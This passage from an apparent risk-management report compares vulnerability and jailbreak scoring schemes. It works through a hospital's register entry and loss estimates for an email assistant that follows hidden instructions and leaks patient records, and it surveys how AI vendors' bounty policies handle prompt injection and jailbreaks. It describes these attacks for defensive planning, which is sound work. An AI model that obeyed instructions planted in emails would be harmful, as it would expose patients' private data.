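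CVSS has limits even for ordinary software. A base score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or, as with the hospital's OpenClaw record, whether the organisation has the software. But CVSS did better than chance in the test by Jacobs and colleagues, where fixing the flaws it rated high or critical covered about 40% more of the attacked flaws than fixing the same number at random would have. Research cited by Resilient Cyber, which found CVSS no better than random selection, therefore overstates the problem.

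### Scores that disagree

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of scoring ordinary software flaws. It applied them to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The four were: CVSS; EPSS, which estimates the chance of exploitation within 30 days; the Exploitability Index, a machine-learning score; and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree. In CISA's version of SSVC, analysts judge whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, and how it would affect the organisation's mission and the public's well-being. Their answers determine the recommended action, which ranges from routine tracking to fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

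The researchers sorted the scores into bands and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between different systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03. These values are low partly because EPSS scores are nearly all very low and CVSS scores are mostly high, so the two would rarely fall in the same band even if they ranked the flaws identically.

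Comparing rankings is a fairer test, and the rankings also differed widely. Only five flaws appeared near the top of all four lists, even when the lists ran to 100 flaws or more. The top 100 flaws in the Exploitability Index and the top 100 in EPSS had fewer than 20 in common, when two lists of 100 drawn at random from 600 would share about 17. Some pairs of rankings, including CVSS and EPSS, were still weakly to moderately correlated. The study covers one vendor over four months, and 142 of the flaws had no EPSS score yet.

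Koscinski and colleagues also criticise EPSS because fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws they followed ever had a score above 50% before CISA listed them. A team that waits for a high EPSS score will therefore miss most of the flaws that attackers go on to use. The probabilities could still be accurate. If 100 flaws each have a 10% chance of exploitation, attackers should exploit about ten of them, and none of the ten will have had a score above 50%.

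Some disagreement is inevitable, because CVSS estimates damage, EPSS estimates probability and SSVC recommends an action. An organisation is better off choosing the score that fits its question than averaging several scores or picking the highest.

Jailbreak scores can differ just as much. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, rates them from 0 to 10. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the number of vendors and models affected makes up 40% of the score, flexibility across subjects 30% and the danger of the output 30%. A prompt that worked on every vendor's models and on any subject would score at least 7, even if it produced nothing beyond what beginners' tutorials contain, but it would be rated CJS-0 on the CJS scale. The 0DIN score helps an organisation judge whether switching vendors would help, while the CJS level is better for judging how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers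 can do.

### One finding with two ratings

Suppose a researcher posts a prompt that makes a leading commercial model help with many kinds of hacking. It works on the first try, and the output is good enough to save experts a lot of time. Nobody has yet seen an attacker use it.

The prompt closely resembles Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak, so a list sorted by CJS level would have it at the top. The evidence shows only that it has been demonstrated, so a list sorted by evidence of use would place it below every method that criminals already use.

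The vendor should act on the CJS level, because it can change the model's safeguards and waiting for evidence of use would mean waiting until someone had been harmed. A hospital that uses the model to write appointment letters should record the prompt under ordinary cyberattack in its risk register and need only decide whether it justifies installing security updates faster.

If the hospital also uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, it should confirm that Microsoft's fixes for ReLeak cover its own Copilot before it spends time on the CJS-4 prompt, because ReLeak could have exposed patient files. The evidence of use is no stronger, since ReLeak too has only been demonstrated. An assessor would probably rate it CJS-0, because the model gives the attacker no help with hacking, but the CJS scale isn't designed for attacks of this kind.

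## Estimating the risk to one's own systems and deciding what to do

A hospital that has confirmed Microsoft's fixes for ReLeak still has to work out what it could lose through its email assistant in the next similar attack, and how much to spend on reducing that loss.

### Mapping exposure

The hospital first needs a list of the AI systems it uses. For each system, it should show what outside content the system reads, what data it can access, what actions it can take and who approves those actions. The head of workplace IT can draft the list from licences, invoices and a search of staff computers, then ask whoever runs each system to correct it. Invoices alone won't show tools that staff installed themselves or AI functions that vendors added to software the hospital already had.

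The result might look like this:

| System | Outside content | Data it can see | Actions | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Any email to staff | Mailboxes, shared files, patient records | Sends email | Nobody |
| Letter writer | None | Name, date and clinic for each appointment | Drafts a letter | The clerk who posts it |
| Website chatbot | Whatever visitors type | Public web pages | Answers questions | Nobody |
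| Coding agent | Public code and documentation | Source code, test passwords | Runs commands | A developer, for risky commands |

The email assistant stands out because it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The chatbot also reads text from strangers and acts without approval, but it can access little private data.

The third column should show everything the system's account can open, even if staff use the system for only a few tasks. An assistant that logs in as an employee can read every folder the employee can, including some that a colleague shared years ago and forgot. The last column also needs checking, because a clerk who sees only a "Send reply?" button can't notice that the assistant has added a recipient.

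The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the US, has written a framework for its examiners that looks at AI in much the same way. It suggests classifying each use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. (The OCC writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "artificial intelligence", following an executive order in autumn 2026. NIST has begun to do the same.)

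Mapping usually turns up permissions that nobody needs, and the hospital should remove these immediately. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025; ERM is enterprise risk management) warns that if an organisation waits to act until it has listed every possible loss, it may suffer some of those losses in the meantime.

### From a finding to a register entry

The analyst then compares the finding with the map. If no system reads the kind of content that carries the attack, or none can do what the attacker wants, the risk manager can close the record. Otherwise, the finding belongs in the risk register as evidence for a scenario.

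According to NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a scenario should contain a source of the threat, an event, a weakness, the assets affected and the resulting harm. In NIST's example, construction workers cut a cable that has no protective conduit, and the enterprise can no longer use its financial systems. The hospital's scenario could read: "An outsider emails an employee hidden instructions. The email assistant follows them as if the employee had written them and sends patient records to the outsider. The hospital has to investigate, inform the patients and answer to the data protection authority."

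EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak would all be evidence for this one entry, because each could lead to the same loss through the same assistant. NIST's entry template also has fields for likelihood, impact, the type and cost of the response, an owner and a status. The assumptions behind the numbers go in a separate, linked record, along with the dates of the last and next assessments.

The entry can go under a heading the organisation already uses, such as data protection. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it mostly changes risks that banks already manage.

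### Estimating the yearly loss

Raff and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the probability of an attack by its cost. NIST also multiplies likelihood by impact, and calls the result "exposure", which is a different meaning from the exposure mapped above. For an AI system, it helps to split the likelihood into three parts:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance an attempt succeeds × chance a success reaches something valuable × loss

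The split is useful because different people control each part. A mail filter reduces the number of attempts, the vendor's safeguards reduce the chance of success, and the permissions the organisation grants largely determine what a successful attacker can reach.

The number of attempts is usually the least reliable input. An organisation can estimate it from its mail security logs, its vendor's detection figures and warnings from its industry sharing group, but all of these leave out attacks that nobody recognised. It should count only attempts that reach the AI system. If 400 malicious emails arrive and the filter stops 360, the count is at most 40, and it may be lower because the assistant may never retrieve some of those emails.

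Organisations can estimate an attack's chance of success from vendors' tests and published research, but these often involve a different model or an easier task than the organisation's own. The 1.6% success rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured, for instance, was for summarising web pages. Attackers can also reword an attack that fails, so the success rate may rise over time.

The organisation can find out most about the third input, the chance that a successful attack reaches something valuable. Someone can log in with the assistant's permissions and see which files they can open, without attacking anything. The estimate still involves guesswork, because an attacker may not know what to ask for.

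Past incidents, lawyers and insurers can help an organisation estimate the loss from an attack, including the investigation, letters to patients, fines and staff overtime. The cost of the system's ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to the cost of an attack. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved in error. An honest borrower may pay the money back, while a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate, so the two errors can differ in cost by orders of magnitude.

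The second and third inputs can also be related. If the most skilful attackers choose the assistants with the most valuable data, multiplying two separate averages will give too low a result.

Suppose the hospital assumes 40 attempts a year, a 2% chance of success, a 10% chance that a success reaches patient records and a loss of $500,000. None of these numbers is a measurement. The table shows the result, and what happens when one input changes:

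| Case | Attempts | Success | Reaches something valuable | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | 40 | 2% | 10% | $500,000 | $40,000 |
| Few attempts | 4 | 2% | 10% | $500,000 | $4,000 |
| Many attempts | 400 | 2% | 10% | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Middle estimate, without access to patient records | 40 | 2% | 1% | $500,000 | $4,000 |

Removing one permission lowers the estimate as much as a tenfold drop in attacks would. The hospital can remove the permission this week, but it has almost no influence over the number of attacks.

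### Why the range matters more than the middle figure

On these assumptions, the hospital should expect 0.08 damaging successes a year, or one every twelve or thirteen years. If attempts are independent, it has about an 8% chance of at least one in any given year. The $40,000 figure is an average annual loss. The hospital would lose nothing in most years and $500,000 in a year with one damaging success.

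The middle figure also doesn't show how uncertain the hospital is about its estimate. The FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* welcomed the mention of two remedies in NIST's drafts. One is to give a low, a middle and a high value for each input. The other is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values and records the result.

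For example, the hospital might be 90% sure that attempts lie between 4 and 400, and 90% sure that each of the other three inputs is within a factor of three of its middle value. If the inputs are independent and lognormally distributed (as likely to be double the middle value as half of it), 90% of the results fall between about $2,000 and $800,000. Their average is about $208,000, five times the middle estimate, because a tenfold error adds far more dollars on the high side than it removes on the low side.

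A range that wide may still be enough to make a decision. In the worked example, each attempt adds $1,000 to the expected loss, and removing access to patient records cuts that by $900. If the removal costs $10,000 a year in extra staff work, it pays for itself at just over 11 attempts a year. A hospital that expects 40 to 400 attempts can go ahead without narrowing the range. If it expects 4 to 40, it has a reason to spend a few days checking its mail logs first.

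### Rare and very large losses

The $500,000 is itself an average. Suppose 99 out of 100 leaks would cost $100,000 each and the other, in which the attacker gets the whole patient database, would cost $40 million. The average is still about $500,000. At 0.08 leaks a year, the hospital would expect a $40 million leak only once in 1,250 years, but that possibility accounts for $32,000 of the $40,000 expected annual loss.

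Setting aside $40,000 a year would not prepare the hospital for a $40 million loss, so the risk manager should enter the two risks separately. The ordinary leak has an expected loss of about $8,000 a year, which the hospital can compare with the cost of prevention. For the database, the hospital should compare the full loss with the largest loss it could survive, known as its risk capacity. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists risk capacity among the topics that new draft guidance on technology risk covers more fully.

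If the loss is more than the organisation can absorb, a low probability is not enough reason to accept the risk, especially when the probability is a guess. A hard limit on what the assistant can do is more reliable. If its account can open no more than 50 patient records a day, an attacker can't use it to copy the whole database in a night, however cleverly they word a malicious email.

Shared systems also create a less obvious risk of large losses. If ten hospitals in a group use the same assistant, their combined expected losses are $400,000 a year, but one successful attack email could reach all ten in the same week and cost $5 million. The group's risk manager can see this shared risk only if each hospital names the product and vendor in its entry.

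Some harm is hard to express in money. If a planted instruction falsifies the summary of a referral letter and a doctor relies on that summary, a patient could be hurt. The entry should describe that outcome in words and leave the decision to someone with clinical responsibility.

### Choosing a response

The owner of a system will decide faster in an emergency if management has already agreed what triggers each response. These are reasonable starting points for a hospital:

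| Response | When it fits | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | The top of the range is within the limit management has set | The owner signs and dates the entry | Review after six months, or when the system gains a permission |
| Restrict permissions | Staff can work without the permission | A demonstrated attack fits the exposure map | Five working days, or the same day if attackers are using it |
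| Add human approval | Staff need the action, but it is hard to undo | A demonstrated attack could cause a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider | Ten working days, with the action disabled until then |
| Switch off | Restrictions can't contain the attack, or the hospital couldn't survive the loss | A confirmed attack on the hospital's system, or on the same product elsewhere while it has no fix | One hour for the hospital's own system, otherwise the same day |
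| Change vendor | Another vendor handles the weakness better | The vendor misses an agreed repair date or doesn't answer | Start comparing within 30 days, decide within 90 |

Restricting permissions should usually come first, because it also limits attacks that nobody has published yet. Raff and colleagues recommend a similar order for machine learning in general. They class attacks as realistic, unrealistic, solvable or impractical, and consider hardening the model worthwhile mainly against the realistic ones. Other techniques already work well against solvable attacks without changing the model. An organisation that deploys a vendor's model generally can't harden it anyway.

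If the email assistant sends 200 messages a day and a person spends 20 seconds checking each one, human approval takes about 278 hours over 250 working days and costs about $16,700 a year at $60 an hour. If the checker catches four out of five malicious messages, approval pays for itself at about 21 attempts. But someone who approves 200 harmless messages a day will probably stop reading them closely. Requiring approval only for messages to new outside addresses might reduce the number to 20 a day and the cost to about $1,700 a year, though it would miss a leak to an address the hospital has written to before.

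If the assistant saves staff 2,000 hours a year, switching it off would also mean giving up $120,000 worth of time to avoid an expected loss of $40,000. NIST counts failing to pursue an opportunity among the risks an enterprise should identify. A temporary shutdown during an attack is easier to justify, provided someone on duty has the authority to order it and staff can work without the assistant. They would have to do the same if the vendor withdrew the service.

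Changing vendor is the slowest response and may not help, since competing models often share the same weaknesses. The hospital will need to restrict permissions in the meantime. If that reduces the loss enough, it may not need to change vendor.

Accepting a risk means that a named person has decided to bear it until a stated date. An accepted risk should have a different status in the register from an entry that is still open because nobody has looked at it.

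### What to tell management

Executives have to weigh an attack on an email assistant against a leaking roof or a shortage of nurses. NIST's October announcement therefore recommends describing technology risks in terms of money, the organisation's mission and its reputation. The report for the hospital's board might say:

"An outsider could use the email assistant to obtain patient records. We estimate an expected loss of $4,000 to $400,000 a year, although we expect to lose nothing in most years. The theft of the whole database could cost $40 million, more than we could afford. We have limited how many records the assistant can open, and we propose to remove its access to patient records, which would cost about $10,000 a year in staff time. We need your decision by 15 January."

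The board needs to know what has changed since the last report and which risks their owners have accepted on its behalf, but not the number of new papers or the names of the attacks. A quarterly report is enough for most entries, but the board should hear within a day if the hospital has switched off a system or found a risk it couldn't survive.

Management has to set limits that staff can apply. NIST distinguishes risk appetite, a broad statement of how much risk the enterprise is willing to take, from the more specific risk tolerance. In its example, the appetite is for email to work during most of the day, and the tolerance allows no interruption longer than five minutes in core hours. For AI, a hospital's appetite might be to accept small mistakes in drafts but no disclosure of patient records. Its tolerance could be that no AI system sends a patient record outside the hospital without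 staff approval, which is specific enough for an analyst to check against the exposure map.

In larger enterprises, each organisation keeps its own register and passes the main entries up. NIST's *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025) covers this step, and *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) uses the registers as input to an enterprise risk profile, the list of priorities that senior executives work from. Entries can only be combined if everyone uses the same units. Dollar ranges are easier to compare than ratings, because one hospital's "medium" may be another's "high".

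### The guidance and what organisations do

NIST's December 2025 documents on risk registers are final. They cover cybersecurity in general, so an organisation has to add the AI-specific parts itself. Witte's document is a draft, open for comment until 7 December 2026.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to organisations of any size or sector. Of its four functions, "govern" covers policies and responsibilities throughout, and the other three roughly match the steps described here: "map" the context and its risks, "measure" them and "manage" them. NIST is revising the framework. Among other things, the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 is still current, and those deletions would not affect how a hospital maps the risks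 of its email assistant.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also lists a 2024 profile that proposes actions for the particular risks of generative AI. A profile for critical infrastructure, which would be relevant to many hospitals and banks, was only a concept note in April 2026.

The Cyber AI Profile is meant to connect AI to NIST's general cybersecurity framework, but it is not yet final. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft in December 2025, and NIST held three working sessions on it in spring 2026. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research, reported in May that NIST expected to release a fuller public draft later in the year. The project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

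The preliminary draft is still useful for its three focus areas, which NIST calls Secure, Defend and Thwart. Secure covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, such as the email assistant. Defend covers using AI in the organisation's cyber defence. Thwart covers attackers who use AI, so a hospital would consider criminals with a jailbroken model here.

Banks also have the OCC's November 2026 framework, but it does not create new supervisory expectations, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

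There is little evidence of how many organisations map their exposure, estimate losses or act on the results. Chang and colleagues report Cisco figures in which 29% of companies call themselves fully equipped against AI threats and 33% say they have a formal plan for guiding employees through the adoption of AI. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. The Cisco figures are self-reported, the 2020 study predates today's assistants, and none of the three numbers measures how common these practices are.

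### Typical errors

Analysts can easily make the mistake of copying a laboratory success rate into the register, because it is often the only number in a paper's summary. Suppose researchers report that an attack worked in 80% of attempts on an older model with no mail filter in front of it. If the analyst enters 80% instead of 2%, the estimate for the email assistant rises from $40,000 to $1.6 million. NIST distinguishes inherent risk, the risk if the organisation had done nothing, from current risk, which takes existing measures into account. A test without the product's defences gives a figure closer to inherent risk, but the register should record current risk. Copying a vendor's reported success rate of 0% is no safer, particularly if the vendor made only a few attempts.

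Another error is to treat the number of papers as a measure of the threat. Ten papers about attacks on email assistants may mean only that ten research groups found the subject interesting. Researchers published thousands of papers on adversarial examples without a documented case of anyone using the gradient-based kind maliciously. NIST warns that people are biased towards threats they have recently heard or read about, and gives the example of someone who worries that future quantum computers make a company's encrypted connections insecure.

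To avoid this, the analyst can note which input each finding changes. A new method that works on the hospital's own product changes the chance of success. Evidence that criminals are sending such emails changes the number of attempts. A free tool that anyone can run might also change that number. A paper that changes none of the four inputs does not change the estimate, however much attention it gets.

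The third error is never lowering or closing an entry. Owners look careful when they raise an estimate and may be blamed if they lower it and an attack follows, so estimates tend to drift upwards, which wastes money. Once the hospital has removed the assistant's access to patient records, checking every outgoing message would save about $3,200 a year and cost $16,700. If the entry still showed the old $40,000, the same checks would appear to save $32,000.

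In NIST's cycle, a response becomes part of the current state once it is in place, and the assessment starts again. The owner should therefore enter a new estimate as soon as someone has confirmed that the permission is gone. An entry can be closed when the hospital retires the system or no longer gives it the access that the scenario requires. The analyst should keep the closed entry and the reason for closing it, because a software update or a new employee's request may restore the permission.

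## What vendors disclose and which reports they accept

A hospital decides which files its email assistant can open, but the chance that a planted instruction succeeds depends largely on the vendor. The hospital can learn a fair amount from the vendor's documents before testing anything. One person can usually read the documents for a single product in an afternoon, and should keep dated copies because vendors rewrite them.

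### What the documents can show

| Document | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure policy | Where to report a flaw, and whether the vendor promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules | Whether anyone acts on the reports |
| Bug bounty scope | Which flaws the vendor pays to hear about | Whether it repairs the others |
| Security advisories | Flaws the vendor has acknowledged | Flaws it repaired silently or doesn't count as flaws |
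| System card, published with a model to describe its abilities and tests | Which attacks the vendor tried, and on which version | How the model behaves in the hospital's own set-up |
| Published response times | How soon a reporter can expect an answer | How soon the vendor will repair the flaw |
| Outside review | Whether someone independent agrees with the vendor | Anything the reviewer didn't examine |

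A vendor with more CVEs than another may simply be more open about its flaws. In its policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI (2025) said it would generally assign them to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers, and it excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI could therefore repair a leak in ChatGPT without issuing a CVE. By contrast, EchoLeak, a flaw in a Microsoft cloud service, does have a CVE.

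Vendors usually state how quickly they will reply to a report, but not how quickly they will fix the problem. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, and Anthropic promises the same in the May 2026 version of its bounty policy. Neither policy sets a deadline for a fix.

Readers of a system card should look for the number of attempts, whether the vendor tested instructions hidden in outside content as well as jailbreaks, and whether the product's own defences were switched on, because a low success rate means little without those details.

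### What 264 vendors accept

The first systematic study of these policies is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, which Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They took 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each vendor's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines.

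Researchers found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and the remaining 21 vendors gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws or AI products. Only 8% of companies that make models had no channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms.

Some policies named particular kinds of AI flaw, and the researchers counted how many accepted each kind:

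| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on very few policies. The 71% for prompt injection is 10 of 14 policies, and the 27% for jailbreaking is three of 11. Those 10 policies represent less than 4% of all 264 vendors, so the 71% is not the share of AI vendors that accept reports of prompt injection.

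Vendors were more willing to accept a flaw described by its effect, such as unauthorised access to data, than one described by its method. Anyone reporting an attack like ReLeak should therefore call it a data leak in the first line. Of the vendors that explained an exclusion, eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said such flaws were hard to reproduce.

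Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors, 17%).** Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explained which AI reports they wanted and often supplied guides or test cases. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, only added AI products or attacks to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI, sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing.
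- **Silent (115 vendors, 44%).** Their policies didn't mention AI, although 49 of them used a bounty platform whose reporting form had a category for it.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors, 39%).** This group contains the 96 vendors with no channel and seven that refused AI reports outright, such as Tripadvisor.

A vendor whose disclosure policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, didn't mention them, yet Cursor fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's computer. A hospital whose vendor has such a policy should ask whether the vendor fixes AI flaws before assuming it doesn't. The hospital should also ask whose model the product uses, because a vendor that builds on another company's model can't repair that model and may not pass reports on to that company.

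The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and with research presented at four security conferences. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The policies and the conference research both concentrated on technical attacks. But the database relies heavily on news coverage, so it will miss many leaks that vendors fixed quietly. The gap between incidents and accepted reports matters more to a ministry whose public chatbot might insult a citizen than to a hospital worried about patient records.

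Vendors also tended to address AI flaws later than researchers did. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the study explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Piao and colleagues note that vendors may have accepted them earlier under general terms.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, so the shares are best read as approximate. It gives the number of academic papers as 260 in one place and 359 in another, and the profiles imply that 53 vendors mentioned AI flaws, not 48. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and several large vendors have changed theirs since.

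### Whether jailbreaks belong in a bounty programme

*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons why Google excluded jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on others hard to assess. Two jailbreaks may be versions of one idea, so Google can't easily tell who reported it first. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case nobody can remove them all.

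Google kept the exclusion when it launched a separate AI bounty programme in October 2025. It argued that a bounty was the wrong format for problems with a model's content and asked people to report them through its products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google has said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines.

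Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let a vendor block a class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. When they tried Google's alternative, they found a thumbs-down button with no acknowledgement and a legal form with no guarantee of action. Neither had room to explain how a jailbreak worked.

Both sides can be right about repairs, since a vendor may block one class of attack quickly and still face an endless supply of others. That supply doesn't justify having no reporting channel for the worst cases. The most serious are universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. The independent evaluator Transluce treats these as security vulnerabilities and warns the developer before publishing, according to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*.

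A narrow competition can also avoid Google's practical objections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt made the model answer five set questions about biological safety. Because the questions are fixed, judges can measure success, and only the first full solution wins the main prize. But the competition covered one model in one app, and people had two months to apply.

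Barton-Cooper and Gleave's criticism of non-disclosure agreements matters more to customers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays invited researchers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Researchers may not disclose the jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

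Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary until a vendor has a fix. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms afterwards, and to warn governments and other affected vendors. Without that freedom, a customer can't find out how many universal jailbreaks researchers reported or how long the repairs took. A customer may have heard of no universal jailbreak in a model only because the people who found one can't talk about it.

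They also complain that vendors grade the severity of reports themselves, often against criteria that researchers can't see, and have a reason to grade low because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. Anthropic's invited programme does use an internal rubric and leaves the decision to Anthropic. The draft CJS scale has public criteria but covers only cyber jailbreaks.

Anthropic has an email address for reporting jailbreaks in general and, on its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, a public form for universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate how few channels there are when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak concerning weapons of mass destruction.

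### Five vendors compared

For most deploying organisations, the rules on planted instructions matter more than those on jailbreaks.

| Vendor | Attacks on a user through planted content | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepted if they work at least half the time | Invited campaigns only |
| Anthropic | Not named in the public bounty policy, which covers code and infrastructure | Invited programme for biological threats; open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
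| Google | Accepted if they leak a victim's data or change the victim's account | Excluded from the bounty; users can report them in the product |
| Meta | Some AI flaws accepted as of 2025 | Excluded |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Sent to a safety email address, outside the bounty | Sent to the same address |

OpenAI's position has changed the most. It used to argue in its bounty rules that model safety issues were not separate bugs it could fix directly. In March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty that covers text that an attacker plants to hijack a user's agent, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). Quinn reports a top reward of $7,500.

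The 50% threshold makes reports easier to check, but it leaves out attacks that an organisation should worry about. If an attack works one time in ten, an attacker who emails it 22 times has a 90% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

OpenAI's separate bounty for ordinary security flaws pays far more. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. A large reward shows that a vendor wants to hear about a flaw, but not how quickly the vendor will fix it.

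SecurityWeek lists prompt injection among the exclusions from Google's reward programme, but Gavish describes the programme as a way to reward researchers who discover new attacks using indirect prompt injection. Google probably pays for the harm to a victim and not for the injection alone. The highest reward, $20,000, is for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the main Workspace applications. Google asks for reasonable notice before publication, but Brown and Jaycox say its payments do not buy researchers' silence.

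Anthropic is stricter about biological jailbreaks than about cyber ones. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an agreement, and can tell other affected vendors and publish once the timing is settled. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the US government reportedly had access to the model suspended, rather than to a difference in risk.

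Anthropic's public bounty policy also states which risks the company leaves to the customer. If a user lets its coding agent, Claude Code, accept edits automatically, the agent can change any file in its working folder, and other software may then run that file. Anthropic doesn't count this as a vulnerability in Claude Code. An organisation that uses the setting should enter the risk in its register.

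There is less evidence about the other two companies. Piao and colleagues put Meta among the vendors that most actively supported AI reports, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise it for excluding jailbreaks. Both can be true, because even vendors that actively support AI reports exclude some kinds of flaw.

xAI offers up to $20,000 for reports of ordinary security flaws but directs reports of prompt injection and jailbreaks to a safety address, according to a version of its security contact file valid until June 2026. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given dangerous instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is a single case, but a customer reporting prompt injection would use the same address.

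A vendor can suddenly narrow the range of reports it accepts. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that on 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software, because it was receiving a growing number of automated submissions and most of them were invalid. Google's AI bounty is a separate programme, but other vendors may face the same problem. An organisation should recheck its vendors' policies at least every quarter.

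### FLARE-AI and outside assessments

A group from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released an open-source reporting tool called FLARE-AI in July 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. It sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected vendors and coordinated repairs and publication since 1988. This should help most with a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because the researcher wouldn't need a contact at each company.

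FLARE-AI is at an early stage and can't make vendors respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent organisation to go further and publish how many jailbreaks affect each model, how serious they are and how long they take to fix. Organisations that deploy these models could use such figures directly, but nobody publishes them yet.

Outside assessments already allow some comparison between developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has used a panel of outside experts to grade developers' safety practices since 2024. In the risk assessment category of its Summer 2026 index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that a C+ means testing of uneven quality with little outside input. A hospital may be able to use the grades to decide which developer to question harder, but they don't separate the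 top three or show how well any email assistant resists a planted instruction.

### Laws that require disclosure

Four laws make some vendors publish safety documents or submit to checks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the three US state laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the Illinois audits. The Next Web reported on the European Commission's new powers in August 2026.

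| Law | Dates | Vendors covered | Evidence a customer might use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The largest AI developers | The vendor's published safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The vendor's published safety framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Results of the yearly independent audit, if the vendor shares them |
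| EU AI Act | Commission can evaluate models and fine providers since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Any published findings or penalties |

California also requires vendors to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours. These reports go to the authorities, so customers may never see them.

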